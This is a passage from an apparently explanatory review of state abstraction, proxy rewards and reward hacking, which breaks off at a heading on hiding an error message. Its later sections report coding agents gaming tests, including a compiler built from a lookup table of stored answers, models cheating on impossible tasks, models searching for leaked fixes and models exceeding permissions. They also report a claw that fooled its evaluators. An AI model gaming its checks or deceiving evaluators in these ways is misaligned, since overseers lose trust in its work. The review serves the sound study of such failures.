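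Merging states can also make transition probabilities depend on earlier actions. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) describes an MDP in which action *a* leads from the first state to state 2a, while action *b* leads to 2b. Taking action *a* from 2a leads to state 3 with no reward, while taking it from 2b leads to state 4 with a reward of 1. If an engineer merges 2a and 2b, the probability that *a* leads from the merged state to state 3 is 1 if the previous action was *a* and 0 if it was *b*. To use a single probability, the engineer has to pick a weighted average of the two, and no average matches the original MDP.

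When a system can observe only cells, its problem is a *partially observable* MDP, in which observations do not fully reveal the state. Starre and colleagues note that policies that respond only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily bad in such problems.

Starre and colleagues also show that merging states can make successive observed moves depend on one another, even when the system has no choices to make. In their example, states 1 and 2 form cell A. From state 1, the system moves to cell B with probability 0.6 and to cell C with probability 0.4. From state 2, these probabilities are reversed. B always leads back to state 1, and C to state 2. If the system starts in state 1, it has a 0.6 chance of going to B the first time it leaves A, and a 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 chance the second time. If the two moves were independent, both would go to B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312.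 The actual probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because a first move to B returns the system to state 1, where the chance of going to B is again 0.6.

Many guarantees for algorithms that learn a model of their environment assume independent samples, so they do not apply to merged states. Using an inequality that allows weak dependence between samples, Starre and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the estimated transition probabilities will very likely be close to the weighted averages T(*c*′ | *c*, *a*). For a given accuracy, their bound requires about four times as many samples as the standard one.

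However, these averages use the weights in the data. In the button example, 8 is an accurate estimate of such an average. More trips along the left route would make the estimate more accurate, but going right and pressing would still give −5. An accurate average is useful for other policies only if the merged states are similar enough that the weights don't matter.

### What merged states need to have in common

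Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, distinguish five kinds of abstraction by what they preserve. Their paper *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* restates the guarantees for each kind. Some guarantees concern planning, in which the system computes a policy from the smaller MDP. Others concern Q-learning, in which the system estimates the value of each action in each cell. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next cell.

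| What the merged states share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of moving to each cell | Optimal | Optimal |
| Value of each action under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| Value of each action if the system acts optimally afterwards | Optimal | Optimal |
| A best action and its value | Optimal | Optimal, but the estimates may never settle unless the system's behavior stays fixed |
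| A best action only | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |

An abstraction of the first kind preserves the model. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) expresses this condition as two equations. Each cell must have the same reward as every fine state in it and, for every action, the same probabilities of leading to each next cell. The averages are then taken over equal numbers, so the weights make no difference and the process on the cells is Markov. Zhang and colleagues call this a strong requirement that many abstractions do not meet.

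The third kind preserves the optimal action values. Two merged states can have different rewards for the same action, as long as the discounted value of what follows offsets the difference. The sum of the immediate reward and that discounted value is then the same in both states, so any weighted average of the two sums is also the same.

In the fourth kind, the merged states have the same best action with the same value, but other actions may be worse in one state than in another. Averaging cannot raise any of these above the best action, so the cell still has the right value when the planner evaluates going there. But the values of the other actions depend on the weights and can keep shifting as the system changes its behavior, which is why Q-learning may not settle.

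The fifth kind preserves only the optimal action. This can go wrong, even though a system that takes the best action in every state cannot do better. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) shows how, using an example with two steps and two actions, A and B. The second step has two possible states. In the good state, both actions give a reward of 3. In the bad state, B gives a reward of 1 and A gives none, so B is a best action in both states. At the first step, A gives no reward and leads to the good state, while B gives a reward of 1 and leads to the bad state. The best plan is A then B, for a total reward of 3.

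Merging the two second-step states makes both first-step actions lead to the same cell. B gives 1 more reward at the first step, so the learner chooses B. It then takes B again, which is the right action for the state it is in, and ends up with a total reward of 2 instead of 3. The merged cell can represent the best policy, but the learner cannot learn that policy from it. Jong and Stone credit this distinction to Andrew McCallum.

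The same failure can occur in the button example. Suppose pressing in x2 gives a reward of 1 instead of −10, so pressing is best in both states. The planner still goes right for the extra 3 and averages 3 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9, although going left would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1.

Jong and Stone's solution is to use the merged states only inside an *option*, a routine that can run for many steps. The system still uses the full state to choose between options and ordinary actions, so it can learn to avoid an option in states where the merging does harm.

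Weaker requirements are attractive because they allow more merging. Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which each state has a column, a row, a color and a counter. One action changes the color, with a penalty that depends on the current color. Preserving the values of all actions requires keeping the column, row and color. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the column and row, because changing the color is never the best action. Preserving only the best action requires just the column, but planning on columns alone gives the wrong policy. The column and row are the best choice for planning, but finding this out required first solving example problems in full.

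### Merging states that are only similar

Few states match exactly, so researchers also ask how much reward a system can lose by merging states that are nearly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman prove bounds on this loss for several versions of the problem, assuming that rewards are between 0 and 1 and that the system discounts them by a factor γ at each step.

If the optimal values of each action differ by at most ε between any two merged states, then planning on the cells loses at most

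2ε / (1 − γ)².

A policy can earn at most 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is useful only when it is below that. If γ is 0.99, the maximum is 100, and the bound is useful only if ε is less than 0.005. Finding ε also requires the optimal values, and someone who knew those would already have solved the problem.

It is easier to compare rewards and transition probabilities. If those differ by at most ε between merged states, the loss is at most

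2ε × (1 + γ(*n* − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where *n* is the number of fine states. This bound is very loose. With 1,000 fine states and γ at 0.9, it is useful only if ε is below about 0.0000056. Starre and colleagues cite a tighter version that uses the number of cells instead of the number of fine states and has (1 − γ)² in the denominator. If the 1,000 states form ten cells, ε can be as large as 0.0055, about a thousand times larger.

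These bounds hold for any weights because they require merged states to be so alike that the mix of states within a cell hardly matters. They therefore also cover a system whose policy changes after it collects its data. The one-step bound on the cleaning robot similarly depended on the gap between a cell's averages. The button example is far from meeting the bounds' similarity requirement. When rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, those for pressing in x1 and x2 differ by 1, the maximum possible.

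Starre and colleagues extend the guarantee to a system that has to learn the model as it goes. They use R-MAX, an algorithm that explores by treating any action it has not tried often enough as though it gave the maximum reward. The number of steps it needs depends on the number of cells instead of the number of fine states, but merging adds a loss that grows with the differences between merged states. The proof assumes that the system can always get back to every state, that rewards are not random, and that an abstraction whose merged states are similar is supplied in advance.

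### Bounds from 2026

More data does not reduce the loss from a bad merge. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, study a system that acts in episodes of H steps and sees only cells. They define the *representation scale* of an abstraction as

H × η_R + ½ × H² × η_P,

where η_R is the largest difference in reward between two merged states for the same action, and η_P is the largest difference in their probabilities of moving to the various cells, added up over the cells. Rewards are again between 0 and 1.

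Up to a constant factor, the representation scale is the most a system can lose per episode by treating each cell as one state. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and merged states differ by up to 0.02 in reward but not in where they lead. The scale is then 0.2, which adds up to 20 over 100 episodes and 2,000 over 10,000 episodes. The loss from learning the environment grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so it increases tenfold while the loss from merging increases a hundredfold. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that two standard exploration algorithms keep their total loss near this level without being given the representation scale, and that in the worst case no system that observes only the cells can avoid the loss from merging.

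The worst case may be unlikely, since it counts a large error in a state that the system almost never visits. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, instead weight each error by how often a policy visits the state. If a model's average errors are ε_r for rewards and ε_p for transitions, its estimate of that policy's value is off by at most

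(ε_r + ½ × γ × V_max × ε_p) / (1 − γ),

where V_max is the highest possible value. A model can now be badly wrong about rare states and still have a good bound.

The bound applies to only one policy at a time. In the button example, an estimate of 8 for pressing is off by 2 in x1 and by 18 in x2. The average error is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 18 = 3.6 for a system that goes left, but 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.4 for one that goes right. Someone who measured the error on the left-route data would get 3.6, even though the planner is about to go right.

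Mustakim and Lehnert also make a good case for merging. In their example, a player searches an endless grid for a goal and learns only whether each step went closer to it or farther away. A system that treats every position as different has to learn what to do in infinitely many positions. One that reduces its past moves and observations to eight possible directions can train within three steps of the goal and then find it from much farther away. Their analysis suggests that this kind of generalization requires a small, finite set of cells. Keeping every state separate therefore has a drawback too, because the system will not know what to do in the many states it has never seen.

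Another approach is to calculate a best and a worst case for each cell instead of an average. According to *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the value calculated from a weighted-average MDP can be arbitrarily higher or lower than the true value, with nothing to indicate how far off it is. The paper compares this with two methods that calculate both cases and guarantee that the true value lies between them. In the button example, pressing in X would have a range from −10 to 10, so going right and pressing would range from −7 to 13, which includes the true −5. A planner that maximizes the worst case would go right and walk away, for a total of 3. This avoids the loss but misses the 8 from the left route, because the range does not include how likely each state is.

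*Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) tries to measure the loss from a particular abstraction. Part of this loss comes from having to act the same way in all the merged states. In the button example, a system that could tell x1 from x2 would earn 9, while the planner gets −5, for a loss of 14. Having to press in both states accounts for 1 of the 14, and choosing the wrong route accounts for the other 13. The exact measure depends on the optimal values, which are unknown, so the paper derives an upper bound that the system can compute. The bound is based on how far the system's estimates are from satisfying the *Bellman equation*, which requires the value of a state to equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The method then splits and merges cells based on the estimated loss.

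### When the reward is already coarse

All of these results assume that rewards are defined on fine states, and describe what happens when those states are merged. A designer often has only the coarse reward, such as a single number for "room clean" or "tests pass". The designer then cannot use the results to check whether the cells are fine enough, because the bounds depend on differences between fine states that the specified objective treats as equal.

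The cleaning robot's specified objective gives 7 to every clean room, so the largest difference in reward within the "clean" cell is 0. If damage doesn't affect which cell comes next, the merged states meet both conditions for preserving the model, and the loss bounds for similar states are all 0. These bounds are correct for the specified objective, but that same objective led the robot to blast the room instead of scrubbing it.

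Better abstraction methods do not solve this problem and may make it worse. An algorithm that searches for the smallest set of states that preserves the specified reward does not need to track the vase, even if the robot's camera can detect it.

The button example is easier to diagnose because its rewards are not coarse. The system receives 10 on some presses and −10 on others, so an engineer who looks at the individual rewards in X will notice the spread. If the designer had entered 8 for every press, the records would contain no sign of a bad merge.

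Systems that learn their own abstractions can miss a bad merge even when the rewards for the fine-grained states are available. Kandemir and Çelikok consider a system that scores each candidate abstraction by how well it predicts its own cells. An abstraction that merges states with different best actions can predict its own cells very well, so the data it generates never lower its score. The GOLF algorithm avoids this by scoring all the candidates on the values they predict. But it calculates those values from the reward, so they omit any damage that the reward omits.

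To apply the bounds to the true utility, a designer would have to estimate how much that utility could vary within a cell, including across fine states that nobody has thought of. In the robot's "clean" cell, an undamaged room and a damaged one differ by 60, which is the whole range of values in the example. With a difference that large, none of the worst-case bounds rules out even the largest possible loss.

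## Reward functions that leave out distinctions that matter

A reward that gives every clean room the same number is a *proxy reward*, which a system trains on instead of the reward its designer cares about. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy in ways that lower the true reward or fail to raise it. Researchers have worked out when reward hacking can happen, and since 2025 they have measured how often coding agents do it.

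### When a proxy can reverse a preference

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two reward functions as *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Ties don't count, so a proxy can be unhackable even if it treats two policies as equal when the designer prefers one of them. Whether two reward functions are hackable also depends on which policies the system can choose from.

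"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" describes a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable, because it never ranks one set of rooms above another that is truly worth more. Any set it ranks higher scores at least 1 more on the attic and bedroom, and the kitchen can offset that by at most 1. But if the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks the attic alone, truly worth 1, above the bedroom and kitchen together, truly worth 2.

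Ignoring differences between rooms can also be harmless or harmful. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for every room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5. Skalse and colleagues say that, roughly, it is safe to leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail that stays in.

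Even the safe proxies fail if the robot can randomize. Under the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, cleaning only the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 but a proxy reward of 0. Cleaning only the attic with probability 0.5, and otherwise cleaning nothing, earns an average of 0.5 on both, so the proxy ranks this worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that in any MDP with finitely many states and actions, if the system can use any randomized policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

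A policy's value is the sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which changing these frequencies raises the value fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in behavior raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. This is still true among policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, because those sets leave room for small changes.

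*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same result in a different way and extends it to systems that plan with wrong transition probabilities, as a system with badly merged states may do. Such a system ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order unless its model ranks all policies correctly or all of them equally. The paper also proves a limit on how large the reversal can be. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the model's probabilities for any set of next states are off by at most 0.01, and the discount is 0.9, then when one policy is better in the model and another is better in the real environment, the two margins cannot both exceed about 0.8 out of a possible 10. With a discount of 0.99, the guarantee is much weaker, because the limit rises to about 50 out of 100.

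### Finite sets of policies

But Skalse and colleagues prove that if the system chooses from a finite list of policies, such as all those that never randomize, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward into a function that reverses some preference. Before the first reversal, some policies tie, and the reward function at that point is unhackable.

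*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that this theorem also requires that the policies' frequencies do not all lie on a single line. If they do, every reward function that isn't constant ranks the policies in order along the line, so any two such functions produce either the same ranking or opposite rankings.

The cleaning robot from the earlier sections is in a similar position. Any non-constant objective defined only on "clean" and "dirty" ranks scrubbing between doing nothing and blasting, although scrubbing is actually the best of the three. One unhackable proxy for these actions gives a reward of 1 for an undamaged clean room and −19 for a damaged one, which ties scrubbing with doing nothing and puts blasting last. But the designer can write this proxy only after splitting the "clean" cell into undamaged and damaged rooms.

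Skalse and colleagues also define a stricter relation. A proxy is a *simplification* of the true reward if it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies, keeps every tie, and ties at least one pair that the true reward ranks differently. They show that some reward functions have no simplification except a constant. For instance, an environment with two states and two actions has four policies that never randomize, and any reward function that ties three of them ties all four. But if the true reward has no ties, a non-constant simplification always exists.

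Merging states doesn't usually produce a simplification. For example, a cleaning method might always leave the room clean but damage something one time in six. If a clean room is worth 10 when nothing is damaged and −50 when something is, the method's true value averages 0, the same as doing nothing. An objective that assigns 7 to any clean room, whether or not anything is damaged, scores the method 7 points higher than doing nothing.

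These theorems are easy to overrate because the definition counts every reversal, however small and however unlikely training is to find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a dishwashing robot that solves climate change instead of washing dishes, which would count as a reversal but is nothing to worry about. They still conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable relative to people's broader values. This is correct for randomized policies, but a designer can't use it to judge how large the loss could be.

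Later work has looked for narrower guarantees. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for a repaired reward is no worse than a reference policy. This guarantee covers only those two policies, so it is much weaker than unhackability, but it may be what a designer most wants to know.

### Rewards that cover only some attributes

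Skalse and colleagues show that a harmful change in behavior exists, but not that a system will make it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a situation in which the system will make such a change, because everything the person cares about competes for the same resources.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, such as money or health, and the person's utility rises with each one. Each attribute has a minimum, and a constraint limits how high they can all be together. The robot's proxy for the person's utility rises with every attribute it covers but leaves out at least one. The robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy until it eventually is as high as possible.

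If this process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

One of their examples is a content recommender. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. The starting point in this table is invented, and each attribute has a minimum of 0.

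| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1. Someone who checked the system early would conclude that the proxy works.

The outcome depends heavily on how low diversity and well-being can fall. If neither could fall below 5, the robot would stop in the second row, which is the best possible outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove when the loss has no limit. In such cases, for any level of utility, the robot will eventually push true utility below that level, whichever attributes the proxy covers, as long as the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is guaranteed exactly when, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a bounded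 set. In other words, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

Diminishing returns are enough to ensure this in the cases analyzed, where the attributes' utilities add up and so do their costs. As an attribute rises, each further unit of resources spent on it must add less utility, approaching zero, and the cost of raising it further must not become negligible. The trade the robot keeps making may be good at first, but it eventually becomes bad.

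The guarantee fails when returns are constant. Suppose two attributes can total at most 10, and each unit of the first adds 2 to true utility while each unit of the second adds 1. If the proxy covers only the first attribute, the robot will keep shifting units from the second to the first. Each unit shifted raises true utility by 1, so leaving out the second attribute does no harm. If the proxy covers only the second attribute, each unit shifted to it lowers true utility by 1.

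The result also fails if the robot cannot affect the omitted attributes, because every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. It can fail too if the person keeps replacing the proxy as the robot works. This remedy, covered later, requires a robot that doesn't waste resources. If the robot might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe course is to switch it off immediately.

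In this model, all states that agree on the covered attributes share a cell. The cleaning example assumed that blasting breaks more things than scrubbing, but here the mix of states within a cell gets worse because of the budget, since the robot raises its score with whatever it takes from the omitted attributes. The least realistic assumption is probably that the robot optimizes forever. Real training stops, possibly while true utility is still rising.

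### Experiments with nine proxies

Pan and colleagues trained systems on nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments. The systems controlled cars on a highway, set social distancing rules in a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers sort the proxies into three classes. *Misweighting* means giving the right considerations the wrong importance. An *ontological* error means using a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time. A *scope* error means measuring only some places or times, such as recording speeds only near the point where cars merge.

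As explained in the first section, scope errors are coarse framings, but misweighting is not. Most of the ontological errors are also coarse framings, since traffic can have the same average speed on two evenings but very different commute times.

| Kind of error | Proxies tested | Proxies for which true reward dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 |

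The coarse framings did worse, but nine hand-built cases are too few to establish a pattern. The classes also overlap. Pan and colleagues classify ignoring the political cost of COVID rules as ontological, although it could equally be described as giving that cost a weight of zero. One of the three misweighted proxies that look harmless in the table, the one in Riverraid, lowered the true reward when the system trained for long enough.

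The clearest example is a system that controls cars merging onto a highway. The goal is short commutes, but the system is rewarded for average speed. Smaller neural networks learned to merge smoothly, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten cars all travel at 17 meters per second while one of them merges. If that car stops instead and the other nine speed up to 20, the average rises from 17 to 18, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination. The system would get the same score if all ten cars traveled at 18.

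Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks tended to score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, as the system switched to a different kind of behavior. Finer control over the cars' acceleration also lowered the true reward, as did more frequent COVID testing, which gave the system better information.

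In most cases, the proxy looked good because it was strongly correlated with the true reward across runs of the same system, even when training on the proxy lowered the true reward. The correlation was weaker after training than before. A proxy may track the true reward in an untrained system but stop doing so after training, because the correlation depends on which states the policy visits, and training changes that.

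The diabetes environment is a less convincing case. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the true reward is the patient's expected medical cost, and the treatment did cost more at prices of $1,350 for a hospital visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Many patients would still want the treatment because it lowers their risk.

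### From boat races to coding agents

The best-known early examples are simpler. In 2016, OpenAI described a boat in a racing game that earned points by circling to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind described a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Part of its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. In both cases, the reward function gave wanted and unwanted behavior the same score.

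Most recent measurements are of agents that write software. Reviewers would have rejected about half of the test-passing patches in METR's study, but we cannot tell from this whether the agents had shaped their code to fit the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) investigates this more directly. Agents had to write 30 programs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel whose reference version has about 110,000 lines. They could see a written specification and tests that check each feature separately. A second, hidden set of tests checks whether the features work together. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might use both in one query. The specification already requires this, so a program that follows it should pass both sets.

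The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but often far fewer of the hidden ones. For Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how it searched for solutions. Longer programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program length, although length was far from a perfect predictor.

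The most extreme case was a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent used an existing compiler to work out the right output for each visible test, then stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table over the real compiler because the table had the higher visible score, which is the kind of reversal that Skalse and colleagues define.

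Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents wrote features that worked alone but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong, because some agents may have tried to connect the features and failed. Showing the agents tests that combined features cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but increased the compiler's by 25. Better tests therefore help with some programs, but the agent also has to be able to write code that passes them.

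### How often agents cheat

Another way to detect cheating is to set tasks that have no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters coding tasks so that an agent can pass the tests only by cheating. Anthropic has its own set of impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of them and Opus 4.6 cheated on 45%. When the prompt told the models not to cheat, the rates were 20% and 37.5%. Because an honest model would always fail these tasks, the figures don't estimate how often models cheat on ordinary work.

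Agents also look for existing answers. Public benchmarks often use bugs that programmers have already fixed, and the fix may be online or in the project's history. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, used an AI model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on one such benchmark. The review classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known fix. In Cursor's own comparison, the same model's pass rate fell from 91.2% to 82.0% under a stricter test setup. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed the answers and blocked internet access, and found that nearly every model tested still searched for the answers, mostly on the hardest problems.

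Whether a copied fix is a bad outcome depends on what the designer wants. A company that wants a bug fixed may not care whether the agent found a correct patch or worked it out. Someone measuring the agent's ability needs to distinguish the two. METR faced this problem when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial* (2026), the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

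The newest models may behave better. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But an agent can special-case its tests without exceeding its permissions, so this evaluation might not catch that behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

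It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero notes that Cursor found they generally do, except for GPT models. He also notes that *ImpossibleBench* found the same, except for Claude models. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measure different things. A model needs skill to look up an answer, but it may write a program whose features don't work together simply because it lacks skill.

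### How training changes what "tests pass" contains

The "tests pass" cell contains both correct programs and programs that only satisfy the tests. In this invented example, an agent can write a program in two ways. An honest attempt passes the tests 60% of the time, and 90% of the passing programs are correct. Special-casing, which means writing code that fits only the tests, passes 95% of the time, and 5% of the passing programs are correct.

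Suppose the agent starts out special-casing 1% of the time, and each round of training reinforces each method in proportion to how often it passes. The odds of special-casing then grow by a factor of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, per round.

| Rounds of training | Special-casing | Tests pass | Program correct | Correct, given that tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 54% | 89% |
| 10 | 50% | 78% | 29% | 38% |
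| 20 | 99% | 95% | 5% | 6% |

The designer might have checked a sample of passing programs at the start, found that 89% were correct, and decided that passing was a good measure. After 20 rounds, the pass rate is much higher, but almost none of the programs work. If a correct program is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, the right reward for passing has fallen from 0.89 to 0.06, while the actual reward has stayed the same. This violates the condition for a correct ranking, which requires one number to be right for every policy the system might adopt.

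Some kinds of optimization don't have this effect. If the untrained agent wrote many programs and the designer picked one at random from those that passed, the designer would get a passing program more often, but 89% of passing programs would still be correct. Training changes this percentage because it changes how the agent gets its programs to pass.

The example also suggests that training is more likely to increase special-casing when honest attempts often fail. On an easy task, an honest attempt might pass 99% of the time, and training would then make special-casing rarer. This fits Gui's finding about hard problems. It also fits *EvilGenie* (2025), which found much more reward hacking on ambiguous problems, where an honest reading of the task can fail the tests. The mixed results on capability are consistent with it too, since a stronger model may be better at both honest solutions and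 special-casing. But none of these studies tracked the mix of correct and incorrect programs during training, so they support this account only indirectly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives more direct support, finding that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raises the rate at which models exploit flaws in their instructions or scoring.

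### Wrong weights, bad measurements and tampering

Finding two situations that got the same reward but deserved different ones doesn't show that coarse cells caused a case of reward hacking, because such a pair can nearly always be found. A stricter test is to keep the cells and change only the rewards assigned to them. If some choice of rewards gives the right ranking, the cells were fine enough and the original rewards were wrong.

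One of Pan and colleagues' traffic proxies made this kind of error by penalizing lane changes too little. In the compiler example, changing the reward values would not fix the problem, because a reward based only on the visible score cannot distinguish a table of stored answers from a real compiler with the same score. If the designer reduced the reward for passing 97% of the visible tests, a real compiler that passed 97% would also be penalized.

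Faulty measurement is harder to separate from coarse cells. Suppose a test system records the wrong result 2% of the time, at random. A program that should pass with probability *p* then gets a recorded pass with probability 0.02 + 0.96*p*. This still rises with *p*, so the ranking is unaffected. Errors do damage when the system can cause them. Rogero recalls a simulated claw that held itself in front of a ball so that a human observer thought it had grasped the ball. "Looks grasped" is a coarse cell that includes both real and apparent grasps, and the claw's behavior changed the proportion of each. But the designer had already distinguished a ball in the claw from a ball behind it, and the observer needed a better view to tell them apart.

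Tampering means that an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. One way to tell it from a coarse cell is to check whether the recorded reward matches what the reward function was supposed to return for the input it received. It did match for the program that ended the test run early with a success code, so the problem there was a coarse cell. If an agent gets into the system that stores the scores and changes a 0 to a 1, the record no longer matches the function's correct output. Splitting cells would not stop this, but restricting the agent's access might. The line is not sharp, because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, a reward function could in principle penalize all tampering if the state recorded its effects. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a similar distinction between flawed rewards and environments that let an agent bypass the task, and also calls the boundary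 fuzzy.

Sometimes the reward makes a distinction that it should not. In April 2026, OpenAI explained why several of its models kept mentioning goblins. Rogero describes how the company had trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and this reward model gave higher scores to text about mischievous creatures. The problem was an extra distinction, so a finer partition would not have helped. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models such cases by writing the reward as

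r = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*,

where *q* is the chance that people would really accept an answer, *s* is an irrelevant feature that the reward also favors, and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5. An answer with *q* = 0.8 and *s* = 0 scores 0.4, while one with *q* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 scores 0.8, so training favors the worse answer.

Coarse cells also don't explain why agents keep cheating after training. The models in Gui's study earned nothing for searching the disk for answers, and there were none to find. Gui thinks they learned to do this in earlier training environments that leaked the answers. If so, a coarse reward could explain how the habit began, but refining the reward now would not remove the habit without further training.

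## Rewards learned from people who see only part of the state

Designers often do not write the reward function themselves. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of behaviors, an algorithm finds a reward function that fits their choices, and the system trains on that reward. The evaluators' view of the behavior determines the partition of states, even though nobody chooses it. If two states look the same to every evaluator, the comparisons cannot show which is better.

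In 2017, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray described an early example, a simulated claw that only seemed to grasp a ball. Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that the evaluators saw the claw only on video and that their positive feedback sometimes rewarded the wrong behavior.

A grader who sees only the final answer sees only part of the state, and so gives full marks to a response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) found that 8.9% of training responses did this.

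### What the algorithm learns

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from evaluators with a partial view. A behavior is a sequence of states *s* in an MDP, and its *return* G(*s*) is the sum of its rewards. An *observation function* turns each state into what the evaluator sees, so the evaluator sees a sequence of observations *o*. The evaluator also has beliefs B(*s* | *o*), which give a probability to each sequence of states that might lie behind those observations. To this person, the observations are worth

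G_obs(*o*) = Σ B(*s* | *o*) × G(*s*), summed over the sequences *s*.

The evaluator prefers *o* to *o*′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × [G_obs(*o*) − G_obs(*o*′)])),

where β is higher for people who choose more consistently. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in value, so with enough comparisons the algorithm can work out every difference. But standard RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything, so it treats the value of the observations as the value of the states behind them.

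All sequences that look alike to the evaluator therefore form one cell, and the cell's number is their average true return, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each sequence is. To rank policies correctly, the weights should be how often each policy actually produces each sequence. Lang and colleagues show that the two averages give a policy the same value if the evaluator knows exactly which policy is running and reasons perfectly about the environment. Training keeps changing the policy, so the evaluator's beliefs would have to change with it.

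### Hiding an error message

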